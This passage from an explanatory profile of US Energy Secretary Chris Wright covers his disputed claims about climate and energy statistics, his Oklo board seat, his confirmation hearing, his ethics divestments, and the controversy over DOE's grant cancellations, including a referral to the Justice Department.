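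Wright also challenged The North Face, an outdoor clothing brand that had refused to sell jackets with an oil and gas company's logo. Liberty paid for advertisements accusing the brand of hypocrisy, since it makes its jackets largely from petroleum-based materials. The campaign fairly illustrated how widely people use oil. It is much less relevant to climate policy, because a jacket keeps most of its carbon while in use, whereas a car engine releases the carbon in its fuel immediately.

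In January 2023 Wright posted a video on LinkedIn in which he said that there was no climate crisis and no energy transition. LinkedIn removed it under its misinformation rules, then restored it the next day after he appealed. His August 2022 slides, *The Importance of Energy in the Modern World* (Wright, 2022), had listed "Climate Crisis" and "Energy Transition" among several common phrases that he called dangerous misconceptions.

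In March 2024 Liberty also went to court to challenge a new Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required public companies to disclose climate risks and, in many cases, their emissions. Wright told the House committee that the rule's real purpose was to regulate climate change rather than protect investors, and that Congress had never given the commission that power. He estimated that compliance would cost more than $4 billion.

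### Disputes over the evidence

Researchers whose work Wright had cited told The Washington Post that he had misrepresented their findings. Reuters reporters Gardner and Groom found that many of his opinions conflict with mainstream science. They noted that he calls climate change a "distant" threat and does not regard carbon emissions as pollution.

Part of this conflict is about values, because people who accept the same estimate of sea level rise can still disagree about how to weigh that harm against cheaper fuel for poor households today. But calling the threat distant is a factual claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the 1.3°C of warming that has already happened, according to Wright's own report.

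Wright has said that hydrocarbons supply about 85% of the world's energy, as they have for decades, and that renewables other than hydroelectric power supply less than 3%. ProPublica compared these figures with the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, a standard reference, which put hydrocarbons at 81.5% and renewables at roughly 8%.

Most of the gap in the renewables figures probably comes from the way statisticians count electricity. A typical power plant turns only about 40% of the heat in its fuel into electricity. Suppose a gas plant burns 100 units of gas to make 40 units of electricity, and a wind farm also makes 40 units. Under direct counting, the gas counts as 100 units of energy and the wind as 40, although both supply the same amount of power. Under the substitution method, which the Energy Institute used for these figures, the wind also counts as 100 units,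 because a conventional plant would have needed that much fuel to make the same electricity.

Direct counting would cut the institute's 8% to between 3% and 4%. That share also includes biofuels and other energy from plants, so wind and solar alone would probably come to less than 3%, as Wright says. His figure is reasonable for wind and solar under direct counting, but too low for renewables as a whole.

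Direct counting also raises the share of hydrocarbons, because it assigns less energy to wind, solar and hydroelectric power. That could explain Wright's 85%, although the share also depends on whether statisticians include the firewood and dung that poor households burn. The 2024 edition of *Bettering Human Lives* says only that hydrocarbons supply "more than 80%", which fits both sets of figures.

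According to ProPublica, Wright rejects calculations like the institute's on methodological grounds. His office did not answer the outlet's detailed questions. Direct counting is a legitimate way to measure how much energy each source produces, but it is a poor guide to how much fuel wind and solar can replace, because nobody needs to replace the heat that a power plant wastes. The substitution method is fairer for that question. It does not help with fertilizer or plastics, though, because they use gas and oil as raw materials, which a wind turbine cannot simply replace.

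Gusek (2024) presented the claim that "no energy transition has begun" to a Texas oil producers' group as one of the report's main findings. Whether the claim is true depends on what "transition" means. It holds if a transition requires the use of oil, gas and coal to fall, because the world was using record amounts of them. But their share of total energy use was slipping, and in 2023 the world added more wind and solar capacity than in any previous year. Wind and solar provided most of that year's growth in electricity generation, so a transition in the power sector had begun.

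## How did Wright go from the Oklo board to the Cabinet?

Liberty also owned part of Oklo, a California nuclear company developing small reactors and hoping to sell electricity to data centers. By his own account, Wright joined Oklo's board in April 2024, the same month he dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago.

### Oklo and the other boards

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more easily. Oklo's planned reactor, the Aurora, is a fast reactor, which doesn't slow them. It needs uranium that is more highly enriched, but it can also run on plutonium and other material recovered from used fuel.

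Wright argued for small reactors at his Senate hearing. He said that the last full-size US reactors took well over a decade to build and cost several times their budgets, whereas factory-made products tend to get cheaper.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chaired Oklo's board throughout Wright's time on it, while Jacob DeWitte, one of Oklo's founders, ran the company as chief executive. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Altman brought Oklo through a merger in May 2024 with AltC Acquisition Corp., his special purpose acquisition company. Such a company has no business of its own. It raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private firm, which becomes a listed company. Altman gave up the chair in April 2025, after Wright had left, to avoid a conflict of interest before Oklo and OpenAI discussed a power supply agreement (Dalton, 2025, *Sam Altman Steps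 Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*).

Wright joined the Oklo board in April 2024, according to his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Wright, 2025). Some accounts say July, but the report is better evidence because he certified it as accurate and a government ethics official reviewed it. The report also lists $45,162 in fees from Oklo and stock units worth $250,001 to $500,000 that he had not yet earned.

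| Organization | What it is | Wright's time as director |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Research Institute | Free-market think tank | From April 2007 |
| Urban Solution Group | Oil and gas services company | From July 2018 |
| Property and Environment Research Center | Free-market environmental institute | From March 2019 |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City | Regional arm of the US central bank | January 2020 to June 2024 |
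| Western Energy Alliance | Oil and gas trade association | From July 2020 |
| Colorado Business Roundtable | Business association | From March 2021 |
| Domestic Energy Producers Alliance | Oil and gas lobbying group | From July 2022 |
| EMX Royalty | Owner of mining royalties | From June 2024 |

The form also dates the Bettering Human Lives Foundation to May 2023, which supports accounts that it was founded that year rather than in 2024.

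### From Gary Johnson to Donald Trump

Wright was not an early supporter of Trump. In June 2017 he told Politico that he had voted for Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate, in 2016. He said that Trump did not share his ideology, and he praised Paul Ryan, then the Republican Speaker of the House. But in 2024 Wright and his wife, Liz, each gave $175,000 to Trump's joint fundraising committee.

Wright presented his views on climate change at Mar-a-Lago that April, and Trump told him he was considering him for energy secretary. The Washington Post reported that Trump had asked about two dozen oil executives there that month to raise $1 billion for his campaign. He reportedly called this a deal, given the environmental rules he would reverse. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked about the report at his hearing, Wright confirmed he had been at a dinner but said under oath that "the President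 put forward no such deal". Both accounts could be accurate if Trump asked for money and promised the policies without explicitly offering one in return for the other.

Wright also had an influential ally in Harold Hamm, the oil producer who founded the Domestic Energy Producers Alliance. After the election, Hamm urged Trump to choose Wright. Trump announced the nomination on November 16, 2024, calling Wright "one of the pioneers who helped launch the American Shale Revolution", according to Ballotpedia. The same day, Wright confirmed in a securities filing that he would give up his leadership posts at Liberty and that Ron Gusek would take over, as E&E News' *Fossil fuels enriched Trump’s DOE pick* reported.

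### The hearing

The Senate energy committee questioned Wright on January 15, 2025. The hearing began with a dispute over his ethics papers. Heinrich complained that they had arrived after business hours the day before, which left senators less than 24 hours to read them. The chairman, Mike Lee of Utah, replied that they had arrived at 5:40 p.m. and that the committee's office stayed open until 6. The Office of Government Ethics published the papers two days after the hearing, according to E&E News' *Wright outlines plan to step away from energy assets*.

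Wright promised to be an "unabashed steward for all sources of affordable, reliable, and secure American energy". When Cortez Masto pressed him to name them, he listed oil, gas, coal, nuclear, hydropower, wind, solar and geothermal. He also told her he expected solar to keep growing.

The transcript from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources records several more specific assurances:

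- Heinrich asked what Wright would do if the White House budget office told him not to fund a program for which Congress had expressly provided money. Wright answered that he would follow the law.
- Hirono asked whether he would keep allocating money for grid improvements as Congress had authorized. He said it was not quite that simple, but that his short answer was yes.
- He promised Senator Alex Padilla of California that the department would publish its unclassified research and not censor it.
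- He agreed to consider how gas exports would affect energy costs for Americans.

Wright was less definite on other subjects. Cortez Masto asked him twice to call the plan to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, unworkable, but he said only that such a project needed local support. He called climate change "a real issue" and told Hickenlooper that he was interested in a new long-term study of energy and climate.

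The sharpest exchange concerned the wildfires then burning in Los Angeles, which had killed more than two dozen people. Padilla read an old social media post in which Wright had called the "hype over wildfires" a pretext for bad government policies, and asked whether he still believed it. Wright replied, "I stand by my past comments." When Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming later gave him a chance to add to his answer, Wright said the suffering was heart-wrenching but did not withdraw the post.

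Padilla also got Wright to agree that oil and gas are mature industries, for which subsidies make less sense. Wright said the federal government's best role was basic research and help for new technologies.

### The votes and the oath

On January 23 the committee approved the nomination 15 to 5. Democrats Hirono, Cortez Masto, Padilla, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Maria Cantwell of Washington voted against it. Heinrich voted in favor despite his concerns about Wright's attitude to climate change, the American Public Power Association reported.

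Some of the opposition concerned issues other than oil and gas. Cantwell doubted that Wright was fully committed to the agreement on cleaning up Hanford, a former plutonium production site in her state, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. Wyden had written clean energy tax credits and objected to Trump's plan to undo them, according to his office's statement, *Wyden Votes No on Advancing DOE and DOI Nominees*.

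The full Senate confirmed Wright on February 3 by 59 votes to 38. According to Ballotpedia's *Confirmation process for Chris Wright for secretary of energy*, 51 Republicans, seven Democrats and one independent, Angus King of Maine, voted for him.

Wright took the oath on February 3, the day of the vote. The Department of Energy's *Statement from Energy Secretary Chris Wright* (2025), issued that day, reports that the swearing-in took place "earlier today" at the department's headquarters, with a formal ceremony to follow later that week. Many biographies say that he started on February 4, which was his first full day in office.

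### What he had to leave and sell

In his ethics agreement, dated January 14, Wright (2025) promised to resign from Liberty, Oklo, EMX and all his other outside posts except trustee of a family trust and co-manager of a private company, Sol 2 LLC. Oklo (2025) confirmed after the Senate vote that he had stepped down from its board.

He also had 90 days from his confirmation, until May 4, 2025, to sell about 40 energy holdings and 27 others. The energy holdings included Liberty, Chevron, several pipeline companies and private stakes in oil and gas wells. The other 27 were in businesses that DOE regulates or has contracts or agreements with, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle.

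Wright's largest holding by far was his Liberty stock, which he valued at more than $50 million. He also reported $2.1 million in salary and bonus from the company, $13.1 million in income from shares that had vested, and more than $5 million in dividends and capital gains on its stock.

Two further payments depended on his departure. Wright held between $5 million and $25 million in unvested Liberty stock units, which he would normally have lost by leaving, but Liberty planned to let them vest on his confirmation. He was also due a 2024 bonus in March 2025, after he had taken office, with a target of $1.07 million. A formula determined four-fifths of the bonus, and Liberty's board committee was to decide the rest on January 21, before the Senate voted.

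Wright began selling Liberty shares on February 4, his first full day in office. *Details emerge on Wright’s stock holdings, DOE firings* (Soraghan and Marshall, 2025) reports that on February 18 the Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate covering nearly 3 million Liberty shares, then worth more than $53 million, and stakes in eight other energy companies. These certificates let officials postpone the tax on a required sale by moving the money into approved investments, such as diversified funds.

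He made most of the sales over the next five weeks. *Periodic Transaction Report* (Wright, 2025) shows that he sold his shares in Chevron, Valero, Energy Transfer and about a dozen other companies on February 27 alone. A second report from Wright lists the sale of his private stakes in Covault and Urban Solution Group on March 7 and the last Liberty sales on March 21, about six weeks before the deadline. The two reports do not cover every asset he had agreed to sell; for example, they list no sale of his stake in GMT Exploration, a private oil and gas producer.

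### Which matters he had to stay out of

The ethics agreement required Wright to stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the value of an asset he had not yet sold. After leaving an organization, he also had to stay out of matters in which it was a party, such as a contract, a grant or a lawsuit. Officials could waive either limit, and neither stopped him from setting broad policy on gas or nuclear power.

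The second limit lasts longer for Liberty than for Oklo. Federal rules treat early vesting as a special payment from a former employer, which triggers a two-year bar. If Liberty let the units vest as planned, the bar runs until February 2027. For Oklo and the other organizations, the bar lasted one year from his resignation and ended in February 2026.

Oklo had business with DOE that year. In August 2025 the department chose it for a pilot program to bring new reactors into operation quickly. The administration was also considering giving Oklo plutonium from government stocks for fuel. In September, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Trump that he was concerned Wright was "acting in his former company's interest". DOE replied that Wright "remains compliant with all ethics and financial disclosure requirements" and pointed to his resignations and the sale of his assets, according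 to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

Under the agreement, Wright could run the pilot program as a whole, but he could not take part in choosing Oklo without authorization. No known public record shows that he took part in that choice or in the plutonium plans, received a waiver to do so, or formally stepped aside from either. In his letter, Markey raised concerns about a possible conflict of interest but did not establish that Wright had broken the agreement.

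### Did he support all sources of energy?

At the hearing, Wright promised to support energy sources on the condition that they were affordable, reliable and secure. He has described wind and solar as unreliable and costly, so he could drop both without technically breaking his word. But he had also told Cortez Masto that solar would keep growing, and told Hickenlooper that he wanted to help drive the work of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado "further and faster".

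His early speeches were much less friendly to renewables. In February 2025 he called Britain's target of net-zero emissions a "sinister goal". At an energy conference in Houston the next month, he said that wind, solar and batteries could not replace the many uses of natural gas. In September he claimed that solar panels could not supply enough energy for the world even if they covered the entire planet. This is wrong, because the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. Still, a secretary can criticize an energy source while continuing to fund it, so the speeches are weaker evidence than the department's budget.

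DOE asked Congress to end funding for its solar office, which supports research on cheaper panels and on connecting them to the grid. The request alone cut nothing, since Congress decides spending, but it is hard to reconcile with support for all energy sources. Even if solar is now a mature industry that no longer needs help, as Wright could argue, the office funds basic research and new technologies, both of which he had told Padilla the government should fund.

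The largest dispute is over grants that DOE canceled. On October 1, 2025, it announced the cancellation of 321 clean energy awards worth $7.56 billion, most of them in states that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Wright told CNN the next day that the decisions were "all based on facts". He again denied political motives to Congress in April 2026 and on June 10, when he told the House science committee that "no decisions were made on politics". Representative Gabe Amo of Rhode Island then asked whether grant decisions should depend in any way on how a state had voted for president, and Wright answered, "They shouldn't, and they weren't."

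DOE's lawyers had already accepted the opposite in a lawsuit by California researchers. On May 15 they signed stipulations, which are facts a party agrees not to dispute. In return, the researchers gave up their right to demand internal documents and testimony. The stipulations, which entered the public court file on July 15, state that DOE chose the October grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". They also rule out any "programmatic, statutory, cost-reduction, or performance-based factor".

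At the June hearing, Wright had offered a partial explanation, saying that an earlier court ruling concerned only the choice of which cancellations to announce and that his department had not made that choice. The stipulations greatly weaken this defense because they cover the cancellations as well as the announcement. They state that DOE ended grants in Democratic-leaning states while sparing others for no reason connected to its priorities. Because DOE chose which grants to spare by location, the episode reveals less about Wright's view of any energy source than about his assurances to Heinrich and Hirono on spending the money Congress had provided.

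On August 4, Amo and Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Wright for lying to Congress. According to their letter, which appears in *Lofgren, Amo Refer DOE Secretary Chris Wright to DOJ* (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2026), DOE's public position through the first half of 2026 was the same as Wright's, that politics had played no part. Picon (2026), in *Democrats refer Wright to DOJ over grant comments*, called the referral an "aggressive escalation" of the Democrats' complaints against Wright.

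The stipulations are strong evidence that Wright's testimony was wrong, but a crime would also require that he knew it was false. The letter infers that he either knew what the stipulations contained or deliberately avoided finding out, because DOE's lawyers signed them more than three weeks before he testified. It cites no document showing that he had read them. The Justice Department does not have to act on a referral from members of Congress, and no charges are known to have followed.
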